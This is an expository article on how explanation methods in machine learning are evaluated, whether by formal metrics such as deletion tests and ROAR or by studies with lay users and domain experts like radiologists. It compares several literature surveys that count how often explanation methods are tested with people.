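# Are explanation methods for machine learning tested with domain experts? Formal and human-centred evaluation compared

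## What it means to test an explanation

An explanation method produces an account of why a machine-learning model gave a particular output, or of how the model works in general. Demand for such methods grew with deep neural networks, because nobody can work out a network's reasons by reading its millions of learned parameters. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) found 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve large computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. Only about one in five included a test with users.

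A doctor reading chest X-rays might use a model that flags an X-ray as probably showing a lung lesion. Next to the flag is a heatmap, which is the same X-ray with colour over the regions that counted most towards the flag. The doctor has to decide whether to believe the flag, and such flags are often wrong. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) ran two image classifiers on X-rays from the United States and Vietnam. Between 47% and 66% of the flags were false alarms, depending on the model and the site.

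Testing whether a heatmap helps a doctor could mean testing whether the colours mark what the model used, whether the doctor finds them sensible, or whether the doctor reads the film better with them than without. Heatmaps pass one of these tests and fail another more often than one might expect, so the result of one test may not answer the other questions.

### Kinds of explanation

The doctor's heatmap is a feature attribution, an explanation that scores each input feature by its influence on the output. Features can be entries in a table of patient data, such as age or blood pressure, or pixels or patches in an image. LIME, a well-known method, repeatedly blanks out parts of the input and fits a simple linear model to the changes in the output. SHAP, another well-known method, uses a rule from game theory to divide the output among the features as if they were players sharing a payoff.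 A feature attribution drawn as a heatmap over an image is called a saliency map. Grad-CAM, a common method for making one, takes the patterns that a late layer of the network detects at each position, weights each pattern by how strongly the score for the finding responds to it, and adds them up. The resulting map shows where the evidence was, but not what mattered about that place. For example, colour over the base of the left lung is compatible with a model that responds to fluid, a rib or a smudge.

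A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, give the example of a brain scan that a classifier wrongly labels "no tumour". Their method searches for a small change to a few pixels that changes the label to "tumour". The altered image need not look like disease, because an auditor wants to know if a medically meaningless change is enough to change the label.

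Concept-based explanations use ideas the user already has. In *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors*, Maksudov, Curran and Mileo (2025) used a network that compresses and reconstructs images. For each finding, such as cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), they took 500 chest X-rays, half of them labelled with the finding, and identified the direction that best separates the compressed codes of the two halves. Moving an X-ray's code along the cardiomegaly direction and then decoding it produces an image with a larger heart, and moving it the opposite way makes the heart smaller. The technique did much worse with small findings such as atelectasis, the collapse of part of a lung.

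### Three levels of evaluation

The usual vocabulary for testing explanations comes from Doshi-Velez and Kim's *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). They complained that the field relied on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it" and proposed three levels of evaluation.

| Level | Who takes part | Task | Cost | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Domain experts | The real task, or a shorter or partial version of it | Highest: experts' time and careful experimental design | The researcher has a concrete application in mind |
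| Human-grounded | Usually lay people | A simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one | Lower: a larger pool of participants, and no experts to pay | The question is about explanations in general, or experts are hard to reach |
| Functionally grounded (formal evaluation) | Nobody | A computed stand-in for quality | Lowest: no participants and no ethics approval | People have already validated the class of models; or the method is immature, or human experiments would be unethical |

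At the top level, radiologists read real X-rays and the researcher counts their mistakes. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding standard for comparison, which is how much an explanation from another human would have helped. One level down, volunteers with no medical training might see an X-ray and its heatmap and predict the model's output (forward simulation), or they might pick the better of two explanations. Formal evaluation needs only a computer. For example, it can blank out the heatmap's coloured regions and check whether the model's score drops.

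For the formal tests in the last row of the table, Doshi-Velez and Kim add a condition that they are most appropriate for classes of models that have already passed tests with people. For example, once someone has shown that people can follow short decision trees, another researcher may reasonably report that a new method yields more accurate trees of the same length. Each of their examples of a formal experiment includes a note in brackets that it assumes someone has run the human experiments. Without those experiments, nobody has established what a better score means. The exception for immature methods is wide, though, since almost any method is immature in the paper that introduces it.

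Nauta and colleagues collect several arguments for formal tests. People tend to favour simple explanations that match what they expected, so a user study can score a method lower even though it reflects the network more closely. Small changes of settings also produce thousands of variants of an explanation, far more than anyone could show to participants. These are good reasons to run formal tests as well as user studies, but they don't show that a method with a high formal score leaves a doctor better informed.

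Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed using a large matrix to find out which formal scores can be trusted for which tasks. Each row is a real task, each column is a method, and each cell records how well people did the task with that method's help. For example, one cell might record how well a decision tree of depth less than four helped doctors identify pneumonia patients under 30 in the United States. With enough cells filled, the techniques recommender systems use to predict a viewer's taste from other viewers' ratings could be used to look for hidden factors that tasks share and others that methods share, and to predict which method suits an untried task. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested that these factors might include how much time the user has, how expert the user is, and how many separate units the explanation contains. Cheap experiments with lay people could then test these guesses one at a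 time.

The matrix would thus connect the three levels, but they admitted that it would be expensive, because every cell is an experiment in a real application. They wanted public collections of problems, ideally linked to domain experts who had agreed to serve as evaluators. The cheaper levels therefore depend on the most expensive one, because a formal score can't be calibrated without the results of those experiments.

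### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities that many papers conflate. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) requires a faithful heatmap to mark all the regions that substantially influence the output, and no others.

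A map can be plausible without being faithful. Nauta and colleagues cite the finding that some saliency maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a routine that traces outlines in a picture without using the model. On a chest X-ray, an outline of the heart and ribs would look as if the model were attending to anatomy. One test is to replace the model's learned weights with random numbers and draw the map again. A map that depends on what the model learned should then look very different. *Signal or noise?* studied classifiers for electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) and found that the maps from most methods lost nearly all resemblance to the originals, but those from three methods kept some even after complete randomisation.

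DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) report the reverse case in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They trained networks in the manner of recent publications, with positive and negative X-rays from different sources. The saliency maps often highlighted the laterality markers, the letters on a film that tell left from right. Radiologists don't diagnose COVID-19 from these markers, but the maps were right about the model. When the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative film, the predicted odds of COVID-19 moved with the marker, and by more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. A doctor asked how reasonable such a map looked would have rated it low, and the rating would have counted against the explanation even though the fault lay in the model.

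Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people should not judge faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. They also rule out users' performance as evidence. In their hypothetical example, a heatmap over a text highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users trust the nicer-looking maps and so make better decisions, although the highlighting does not show how the model works. The same reasoning applies to less extreme cases, so a successful trial with radiologists would show that a heatmap is useful, but not whether it is faithful.

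The distinction between faithfulness and plausibility is easier to overlook with language models, because they generate fluent explanations of their own outputs. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that these self-explanations are plausible by default. Researchers also cannot directly compare them with the model's true reasoning. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that researchers can assess faithfulness only through proxies, which rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of it.

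An explanation can also be tested on whether it distinguishes the model's correct answers from its wrong ones. Chapagai and colleagues computed how strongly each heatmap concentrated on the chest rather than the rest of the image, and tested whether this measure of anatomical plausibility separates correct flags from false alarms. For one of their models, at the hospital that supplied the training data, the measure scored 0.484, where 0.5 is chance, while the model's own confidence scored 0.646. At the Vietnamese hospitals the measure did better for that model, at 0.618, though still worse than confidence. The heatmaps had passed the test with randomised weights, so they depended on what the model had learned. But a confident false alarm arises from strong apparent evidence for the finding, and that evidence lies in the chest, as it does when the finding is real. Chapagai and colleagues ran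 no study with readers, and they note that they cannot say how radiologists would use the heatmaps.

### What to compare with what

Finding that out requires radiologists and a fair comparison. Suppose, with invented numbers, that radiologists read 80% of films correctly alone, 86% with the model's flag, and 86% with both the flag and the heatmap. A study that compared only the first and last conditions would report a gain of six percentage points from "explainable AI", even though the flag alone produced the whole gain. The incremental effect of the heatmap, the change it causes beyond that of the flag, is zero.

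Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, make this complaint about some earlier work with experts. In their own experiment, they randomly assigned radiologists to see either a model's score for each chest X-ray or the same score with a heatmap. The heatmap group did better by 4.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3). *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports the same kind of comparison for 76 dermatologists. Their balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on diseased and healthy cases) rose from 79.9% with predictions alone to 82.7% with predictions and explanations. The effect varied considerably between dermatologists, with 34 improving and 20 getting worse.

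Senoner and colleagues had no group of unaided radiologists. Such a group also matters because a model's wrong flags can make radiologists less accurate. A heatmap that restores half of the lost accuracy will look beneficial compared with the flag alone, even though the radiologists would have done better without the model.

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) express the comparison in terms of decision theory. Let *B* be the average score of people who see the case, the prediction and the explanation, and let *B*₀ be their average score when they see only the case and the prediction. The behavioural value of the explanation is *B* − *B*₀, which can be negative. They also prove that an ideal reasoner, who knows all the relevant probabilities and already has the case and the prediction, gains nothing from an explanation computed from those two things, because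 it contains no new information about the patient. Any benefit must therefore come from the ways in which real people fall short of the ideal, such as overlooking a small shadow on the film. This is a strong argument for testing with the intended users, because a radiologist and a layperson overlook different things. The unaided group's scores also help show how much room there is for improvement. If experts working alone already extract nearly everything the films contain, no explanation could improve their scores much on that task.

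A fourth group would receive a placebo explanation, a random or irrelevant one. A heatmap might help merely because it makes the doctor look longer, whatever it highlights. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) reserves the term "placebo-controlled" for user studies that compare a sham with a working system, and it found only four in its literature search. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews. Heatmaps over the words raised accuracy by 0.10, and heatmaps that highlighted words at random raised it by 0.07. The confidence intervals overlap, so the content of the real heatmap may have contributed rather little. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) used a similar design for written explanations. Accuracy was 45.0% at baseline, 45.8% with a placebo text and 47.9% with a real one, with no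 significant difference. The judges were two language models, however, so the result is weak evidence about doctors. A sham heatmap would be hard to defend with live patients, so a placebo group probably belongs in studies of archived films.

### What to measure

A doctor may report liking the heatmap in a questionnaire, or may understand the model better and so predict its output on the next film. Neither implies a better diagnosis. Jessica Hullman, in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, calls such outcomes "upstream" of performance on the task, and complains that many studies stop there. A hospital would mostly care about the quality of decisions, but even that can conceal whether the doctor notices when the model is wrong, which is usually why people want the heatmap.

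In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians received diagnostic advice with or without marks on the X-ray. The study separately recorded the accuracy of their diagnoses, their ratings of the advice and their confidence. Because all the advice was correct, the experiment could not test whether the marks help physicians reject bad advice or encourage over-reliance, the acceptance of a model's output when it is wrong.

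The experiment by Senoner and colleagues included only a few wrong outputs. It used 50 X-rays, seven of them with lesions, and the model's reported detection rate and balanced accuracy imply that it missed two lesions and raised three false alarms. A radiologist who accepted every output would have been right on the other 45 X-rays. Average performance across all 50 can rise because doctors follow the model more readily when it is right, even if they do no better on the five it gets wrong. Measuring error detection requires scoring the model's mistakes separately, and a good model makes so few that researchers usually have to look for more.

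## How often explanations are tested with people and with experts

Few papers on explanation methods report an experiment like the one Senoner and colleagues ran with radiologists. Several groups have estimated the share of papers that test explanations with people, and the main estimates range from 0.7% to 22%. They differ mostly because the groups collected different papers and identified tests with people in different ways. Only one of the broad counts reports domain experts separately, and their share is about 5%. Medical imaging is an exception, because researchers there quite often show their explanations to a clinician, though many only ask whether the explanation looks right.

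### New methods at computer science conferences

Most early surveys covered few papers. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg found no empirical testing in any of the 23 papers from a 2017 workshop on explainable AI. Wells and Bednarz (2021) found no user testing in 17 of 25 papers on explanations for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) cite both results in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* before reporting their own. Nunes and Jannach reviewed a larger set of 190 studies from 1990 to 2017 that presented an explanation technique or tool. Only 21% contained any evaluation beyond toy examples, and that figure includes evaluations without people.

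Nauta and colleagues made a larger and more detailed count. They found 606 papers at their twelve conferences with words such as "explain" or "interpret" in the title, then discarded workshop papers, tutorials and papers on other subjects. For each of the 312 papers that introduced an explanation method, they recorded how its inventors had tested it. In 33% of these papers, the inventors gave only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that they may have picked because they look reasonable. In 58% they computed some measure of quality, and in 22% they ran a user study; some did both. Of the papers with a user study, 23% used domain experts. By multiplication, that is about 5% of the 312 papers, or roughly 16 in seven years.

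The true figure could be somewhat higher, because Nauta and colleagues did not read appendices, where authors with a tight page limit may well put a user study. The count also covers only the 312 papers that introduced methods, so it misses any later tests with doctors by other researchers. The 5% is therefore not the share of methods that experts ever test. That share is probably higher among a handful of popular methods, such as Grad-CAM, and close to zero among the rest.

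Evaluation became more common between 2016 and 2020, but the growth was in computed tests. The share of papers with only anecdotal evidence fell, while the share with a user study stayed at around 20%. Many of the computed tests were also narrow. Nauta and colleagues list twelve properties of explanations, including correctness (their word for faithfulness), compactness and coherence (agreement with what people already know or believe). In 73 papers, the inventors of a method measured only one of the twelve, often coherence. They might, for example, compare a heatmap with the outline a radiologist had drawn around a lesion. This is a formal evaluation because no one is asked to judge the heatmap, but it measures plausibility.

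*An Overview of the Empirical Evaluation of Explainable AI (XAI)* (Naveed, Stevens and Robin-Kern, 2024) misquotes the share of research evaluated with domain experts as 23%, which is more than four times too high. The 23% cannot be right, because the same sentence puts studies with human subjects at 22%, and that group includes every study with experts. A figure from a 2018 review by Adadi and Berrada has also been reported inconsistently. Naveed and colleagues report that only 5% of the studies in that review conducted an empirical evaluation, by which they mean one with users. Nauta and colleagues describe the same 5% as papers that evaluated their method and quantified its relevance, which a researcher can do without users.

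In the position paper *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) examined 617 more recent papers that primarily claim to study explainability. The papers came from six meetings of three large machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) between 2023 and 2025. The researchers used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to answer twenty yes-or-no questions about what each paper claims. According to the model's answers, 77% of the papers propose a new method and 56% claim experiments on faithfulness, but only 11% claim a user study with real people. In a separate survey by the same group, about the same share of practitioners had run a user study.

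The group checked only 25 of the model's more than 12,000 answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. On average, only one of the 25 would have been about user studies. If the model wrongly answered "yes" to that question for 12% of papers, errors alone could produce a figure like 11%. This is unlikely, because spotting a user study is easier than judging whether a paper is mainly theoretical. The share also varied little between conferences, from 8.6% to 11.4%. However, a model that consistently misread a certain phrase would also produce stable figures, so the true share could differ from 11% by a few points.

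The difference between 22% and 11% doesn't necessarily mean that user studies have become half as common, because the two groups looked at different conferences. Nauta and colleagues included CVPR, a computer vision conference, and ACL, a conference on language processing. When Moshkovitz and colleagues applied their questions to papers from CVPR 2025 and ACL 2025, they found user studies in 19% of 79 relevant papers and 20% of 108. These figures are rough because the samples are small, but they are close to the steady 20% that Nauta and colleagues found years earlier.

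The topics have also changed. Feature attribution was the most common kind of explanation in the older papers but the main topic of only 18% of the newer ones. Another 19% were about mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the computations inside a network. Many researchers in that area want to understand networks and have no particular user in mind. Moshkovitz and colleagues say they are not criticising such work, but they include it in the 617 papers, which lowers the percentage. Neither research team covered conferences on human-computer interaction, where Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that user studies are more common.

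### The 0.7% figure

Suh and colleagues wanted to cover the whole literature rather than a few conferences, so they spent three months with a professional librarian refining searches of Scopus, a large database of publications and preprints. A broad search found 18,254 papers whose titles or abstracts had words such as "explainable" or "interpretable" close to "AI" or "machine learning", or the abbreviation XAI. Narrowing the search to papers that also used terms for testing with people left 253. Three people with a background in the field scored each of these. They set aside 16 as off topic, found a test with people in 128 and none in the other 109. The 128 papers are 0.7% of the 18,254.

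Nearly half of the on-topic papers that mentioned something like "user evaluation" or "human feedback" in the title or abstract, 109 in all, had not tested their explanations on anyone. Some authors claimed that their method was explainable by design and so needed no test. Others had compared its output with labels that people had produced earlier, or had trained the model on data from people. A few had built their model with domain experts but never formally tested it with them. Suh and colleagues do not accept such help as a substitute for a test. They cite earlier work by a co-author, Ho Chit Siu, as evidence that experts can be badly overconfident about how well they understand a method they helped to make. Knowing about the problem didn't seem to help much either. Eleven of the 253 papers cited Miller, Howe and Sonenberg's complaint about missing tests, and five of those eleven had no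 test with people.

The 0.7% is less reliable, because it counts the other 18,001 papers as having no test with people, although nobody read them. The narrower search could have missed such tests. It required "human", "human-subject", "user" or "end-user" to come just before "experiment", "test", "trial", "evaluation", "validation", "feedback" or "interview". It did not include "study", although "user study" is the ordinary name for such a test, or "participants", "experts" or the name of any profession. An abstract that reported a randomised experiment with thirty radiologists could easily pass the broad search and fail the narrower one. An abstract with the phrase "evaluated with users" could too, because the words come in the wrong order.

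The narrower search would have found no match in the abstract of *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025), even though the abstract contains the phrase "user studies" six times. This position paper analysed 607 explainable AI papers that feature user studies.

The 607 papers are also hard to reconcile with Suh and colleagues' 128, as are the 220 papers with user studies that Peters and Carman (2023) found in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*. Those papers were published between 2012 and July 2022, and the search terms did include "user study". The yearly count rose from 6 in 2018 to 84 in 2021, so a search that continued past 2022 should have found many more. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) is a selective review, but even it analysed 97 core papers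 from about five years, which is close to 128.

Part of the gap may come from differences in what each group counted. Suh and colleagues left out workshop papers and looked for tests of a method that the paper itself proposed, whereas a user study can also test someone else's method. But they read only 253 papers, so their narrower search must have excluded many of the 607 unless most of those are missing from Scopus. If all 607 were among the 18,254, the share with a user study would be at least 3.3%, which is still low but nearly five times the published figure.

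Suh and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that even if their search were off by a factor of ten, only 7% of the literature would have tested with people. This supports their general conclusion that most papers have no such test, but not the number in their title. A factor of ten may also be too small, since the rate Nauta and colleagues found is about thirty times higher than 0.7%. Reading a random sample of the discarded papers would have answered the objection better. If just 2% of the 18,001 contained a test with people, that would add 360 papers to the 128 and bring the share to 2.7%.

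The percentage also depends on which papers are counted. Nauta and colleagues counted only papers that introduced a method, and Moshkovitz and colleagues only papers mainly about explainability. Suh and colleagues' 18,254 papers include any with the right words in the title or abstract, so a paper on predicting crop yields that includes a SHAP chart could be among them. When they removed the same proportion of off-topic papers from the whole collection as they had found among the 253, the result stayed at about 0.7%. But by "off topic" they meant surveys, philosophical arguments and summaries of graduate students' work, so this correction would not remove the crop-yield paper. They accept that some scientific papers use explanations to discover things about nature and may not need broad testing with people, but they suppose that such papers are a small minority.

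The 0.7% is therefore best taken as a minimum for all papers that mention the topic, while the 11% and 22% describe papers mainly about explanation that were accepted at selective conferences. By any of these figures, more than three-quarters of the papers include no test with people.

### Who takes part

Pičulin and colleagues judge most of the user studies in the 607 papers they reviewed to be a poor match for real users and real settings, so a paper that tests explanations with people may still provide little evidence about professionals. They also complain that most of the studies lack reproducibility, a discussion of limitations, a comparison with a baseline, or placebo explanations. The missing baselines are the most serious problem here, because researchers cannot measure an explanation's incremental effect without one.

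Peters and Carman examined how researchers justified their sample sizes in the 220 papers they reviewed, and how widely those researchers generalised their results. They worry that an explanation that suits one group of people may not suit another. For example, if forty students find a heatmap clear, a hospital that reads the abstract may take this as evidence that radiologists will too, even though the study only tested students.

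Papers sometimes don't make clear who their participants were. Of the 128 papers Suh and colleagues examined, 13 gave no number of participants and three gave only an approximate one. Many did not disclose the participants' expertise, education or workplace, or whether they had any connection with the authors, whose colleagues would have a reason to judge a new method favourably. Many papers relied on college students, which is a doubtful choice when the intended users are pilots, doctors or cybersecurity experts.

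The tasks were also often easy. Suh and colleagues describe studies that asked participants whether an explanation was explainable, yes or no. Others asked participants to choose between the new explanation and a clearly worse one, with grammatical errors or faulty logic. Participants could choose the new explanation every time even if it didn't help anyone do a job better.

The count can therefore depend heavily on a reviewer's standard for a user study. Naveed and colleagues cite a review by Anjomshoae and colleagues in which 59% of studies had only an informal user study and 9% had a thorough evaluation with well-defined metrics. Most of that literature counts as tested only if informal studies are included.

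Naveed and colleagues also sorted the studies in their review by purpose. They classed 69% as tests of general ideas about explanation, 24% as work on evaluation methods, and 7% as driven by a particular field of application. The studies of general ideas were often well controlled, but they tended to use fictional or simplified tasks and participants who would never use the system, commonly recruited from an online panel. Naveed and colleagues found their papers partly by following references, and they considered some of their own studies for inclusion, so the 7% describes their sample better than the field. It is still broadly consistent with the 5% from Nauta and colleagues.

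Studies that include experts may have very few of them. Suh and colleagues noticed a number of papers with only two or three, which they attributed to the difficulty of recruiting experts, especially ones not already working on the tool. Results from such a small group can easily mislead. In the melanoma experiment, 34 of the 76 dermatologists improved when they saw explanations. If a researcher had picked three of the 76 at random, there would have been about a one in twelve chance that all three had improved, and about a one in six chance that none had.

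### Cancer and dental imaging

In cancer imaging, explanations are tested with experts more often than with computed metrics. In *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues (2026) reviewed the full texts of 371 studies from 2017 to 2024 that applied explanation methods to CT, MRI, ultrasound and other radiological scans. Nearly half of the studies (178) reported no validation of their explanations. Of the 193 that did, 104 relied on experts or users, 74 on a mixture of methods, 10 on computed metrics and 8 on a comparison with clinical knowledge, with a few studies counted in more than one category. Experts or users therefore took part in at least 28% of all the studies, and in up to 48% if every mixed validation included them. Fewer than 3% of all the studies relied on computed metrics alone.

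Nauta and colleagues had found nearly the opposite, with computed measures in 58% of papers and tests with experts in 5%. The difference probably arises because researchers presenting a new method at a machine-learning conference have to show that it outperforms others, and a computed score is the quickest way to do so. In cancer imaging, researchers usually add a heatmap or a ranking of features to a trained model, and their team may already include a radiologist who can look at the heatmaps in an afternoon.

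Another reason to doubt the 0.7% is that Fotopoulos and colleagues found 104 studies with expert or user-based validation in one branch of medicine, while Suh and colleagues found 128 tests with people in the entire literature. An abstract about cancer scans is more likely to mention "radiologists" than "user evaluation", so the narrower search would have missed such papers.

Fotopoulos and colleagues may also have applied a looser standard. They drew their categories of validation from whatever the studies reported instead of fixing them in advance. Their "expert or user-based" category could therefore include both a study in which one radiologist looked briefly at five heatmaps and one in which thirty radiologists read films under controlled conditions. They also excluded papers that mention explainability only superficially, which raises the share of validated studies among the rest.

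*Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* (Al-Hammad, Khatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) separates expert review of explanations from reader studies, which the cancer review does not. It covers 61 studies of dental X-rays, scans and photographs, most of which used Grad-CAM heatmaps. Clinicians or other experts reviewed the explanations in 28 studies (46%). Only 16 (26%) included a reader study, in which clinicians or other readers assess cases or model outputs in a structured way. Reader studies defined this way need not compare readings with and without the explanation, so probably even fewer studies measured the effect of adding one. One study measured trust, and three measured usability.

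None of the 61 studies tested faithfulness. In 56 of them, the researchers checked whether the highlighted region made anatomical sense, but mostly by eye. Al-Hammad and colleagues write that expert appraisal can establish that an explanation looks plausible, but finding out whether it changes what clinicians do requires a reader study.

The machine-learning papers have the opposite gap. Over half of those that Moshkovitz and colleagues examined claim to test faithfulness, but only 11% include any user study, so no more than 11% could have involved an expert.

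### The counts side by side

A dash in the table means that the reviewers did not count that item or that the text above has no separate figure for it. The last three collections contain only papers with user studies, so the table shows the number of papers for them, not a share.

| Review | Papers examined | How the reviewers coded them | Tested with people | Tested with domain experts | Computed tests |
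|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller, Howe and Sonenberg | 23 papers from a 2017 workshop | Read the papers | None | None | None |
| Wells and Bednarz | 25 papers on reinforcement learning | Read the papers | 8 of 25 | – | – |
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 papers with a new method, twelve conferences, 2014–2020 | Read the main text, not appendices | 22% | About 5% | 58% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 papers on explainability, three conferences, 2023–2025 | A language model answered questions about each paper's claims | 11% | – | 56% claim to test faithfulness |
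| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 papers in Scopus, about a decade | Keyword search, then three readers for each of 253 papers | 0.7%, a floor | – | – |
| Fotopoulos and colleagues | 371 studies of cancer imaging, 2017–2024 | Read the full text | 28% to 48%, experts and other users together | – | Under 3% by metrics alone |
| Al-Hammad and colleagues | 61 studies of dental imaging, 2022–2026 | Two reviewers extracted the data | 26% with a reader study | 46% with a review by clinicians or other experts | None for faithfulness |
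| Rong and colleagues | Papers with user studies, about five years | Selected for having a user study | 97 papers | – | – |
| Peters and Carman | Papers with user studies, 2012 to July 2022 | Selected for having a user study | 220 papers | – | – |
| Pičulin and colleagues | Papers with user studies | Selected for having a user study | 607 papers | – | – |

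## Formal tests without people

Over half of the papers that Nauta and colleagues counted included a computed measure of quality. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) gathered 362 publications that each proposed a formal test or a variant of one, and sorted the more than 400 tests into 41 groups. Eighteen groups aim to measure faithfulness and twelve plausibility, with some overlap, and the others cover properties such as size, stability and computing time. Few of the tests have a threshold that separates good explanations from bad ones, so a researcher can usually report only that one method scored higher than another.

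### Deleting features

If a heatmap marks the parts of an X-ray that a model relied on, blacking out those parts should lower the model's score for the finding. Dembinsky and colleagues list 75 publications with tests built on this idea.

In the deletion test, the researcher ranks the features by their attributions, replaces the top one with a neutral value called the baseline (black, for example, if the feature is a pixel), and records the model's output. The researcher then replaces the second feature as well, then the third, until none are left. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, define the score as the sum of the recorded outputs:

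Deletion = *f*(*x*₁) + *f*(*x*₂) + … + *f*(*x*ₙ)

Here *f* is the model, *n* is the number of features, and *x*ₖ is the input with its *k* highest-ranked features set to the baseline. A lower score is better, because a good ranking makes the output drop early. The insertion test starts from an input of only baseline values and restores the features in order of rank. A higher score is better in this test, because a good ranking makes the output rise early.

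Both tests use only the order of the features. Faithfulness correlation also uses the size of each attribution. As *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes it, the researcher takes subsets of the features, adds up the attributions in each subset, and measures how far the output falls when those features go to the baseline. The score is the correlation between the two quantities:

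Faithfulness correlation = corr( sum of φᵢ for *i* in *S*, *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without *S*) )

Here φᵢ is the attribution of feature *i*, and the correlation runs over the chosen subsets *S*.

For example, the model *f* = 3*a* + *b* + 0*c* outputs 4 when all three features equal 1. With a baseline of zero, deleting *a* alone lowers the output by 3, deleting *b* lowers it by 1, and deleting *c* changes nothing. The attribution (3, 1, 0) matches these drops exactly, so its correlation with them is 1.0. The attribution (1, 3, 0) swaps the importance of *a* and *b*, and its correlation is only 1/7, or about 0.14. The first attribution also does better on the deletion test, where a lower total is better. Deleting features in its order gives outputs of 1, 0 and 0, which add up to 1, while the second attribution's order gives 3, 0 and 0, which add up to 3.

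Suppose that *b* is fluid at the base of a lung and *a* is a tag that one scanner prints in the corner of its films. The hospital used that scanner for most of its sickest patients, so the model learned to rely on the tag. The attribution (3, 1, 0) still has a perfect score of 1.0, because neither formula contains anything about what the features mean. The score is correct as a measure of faithfulness, since the tag does supply three-quarters of the output. But it stays the same however doctors interpret the heatmap. One who doesn't know what the tag is may dismiss the colour over the corner of the film as a glitch and go on trusting the flag, while another might recognise the tag and stop trusting the flag.

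### Inputs unlike the training data

The deletion test assumes that the output falls because information has been removed. But an X-ray with black squares on it looks unlike anything in the training data, and a model may respond erratically whatever the squares cover. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) found in *F-Fidelity* that a standard deletion-based measure sometimes scored completely random explanations above explanations that matched the known right answer.

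In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The researcher computes a heatmap for every image, deletes the highest-ranked pixels (say, the top 30%), trains a new model from scratch on the altered images, and measures how far its accuracy falls below the original model's. The new model is trained on images with deleted pixels, so these are no longer unfamiliar input. If its accuracy is much lower, the deleted pixels held information that the remaining ones do not.

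But the heatmaps explain the original model, not the retrained one. Suppose the scanner with the tag also leaves a faint grey border on its films. Once the tag is gone, the new model can learn to use the border and lose hardly any accuracy, even though the original model relied on the tag. Dembinsky and colleagues therefore regard ROAR as a test of how informative a method's chosen features are on average, not of whether any particular explanation is right. ROAR also takes a lot of computation, because each explanation method needs its own retrained model.

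Another fault is that the shape of the deleted area can reveal the answer. If a heatmap covers an enlarged heart precisely, deleting those pixels leaves a hole of the same shape, which the new model can learn to recognise. Yao Rong and colleagues pointed out this problem in 2022 and proposed ROAD, short for "remove and debias". It fills each deleted pixel with a noisy average of its neighbours, which makes the hole harder to detect, and it needs no retraining.

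Zheng and colleagues briefly train a copy of the model on inputs with random deletions, then use that copy to test every explanation method. Because the training deletions don't depend on any explanation, their shape contains no clues to the correct answer. During the test, they delete a random portion of the highlighted features, and never more of the input than they deleted in training. To check the procedure, they made explanation methods progressively worse by adding random errors, so they knew the correct ranking in advance. On images, text and time series, their score recovered this ranking better than earlier scores did. However, it reflects the behaviour of the adjusted copy, not the original model that a hospital would use.

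### The choice of baseline

Instead of setting a deleted feature to zero, the researcher could replace it with its average across the hospital's films. Suppose that 90% of those films have the scanner tag and 20% show fluid. Deleting *a* now lowers the output by 3 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.3, and deleting *b* lowers it by 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The correlation for the attribution (3, 1, 0) falls from 1.0 to 0.19, and for (1, 3, 0) it rises from 0.14 to almost exactly 1.0. Neither baseline is wrong, because they make different comparisons. Using zero compares this film with one that has no tag and no fluid, while using averages compares it with a typical film from this hospital, which nearly always has the tag.

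Picard and colleagues study this problem for all linear models, in which the output is a weighted sum of the features. They prove that with a zero baseline, methods that rank features by weight times value get the best deletion score. With a baseline that adds random noise between 0 and 1, they conclude that the best methods rank features by weight alone, highest first. The second proof has a sign error. Adding this noise to a feature with a positive weight raises the output, so by their own definition that order gives the worst deletion score and the reverse order gives the best. Their main point still holds, because the ideal order depends on the baseline either way.

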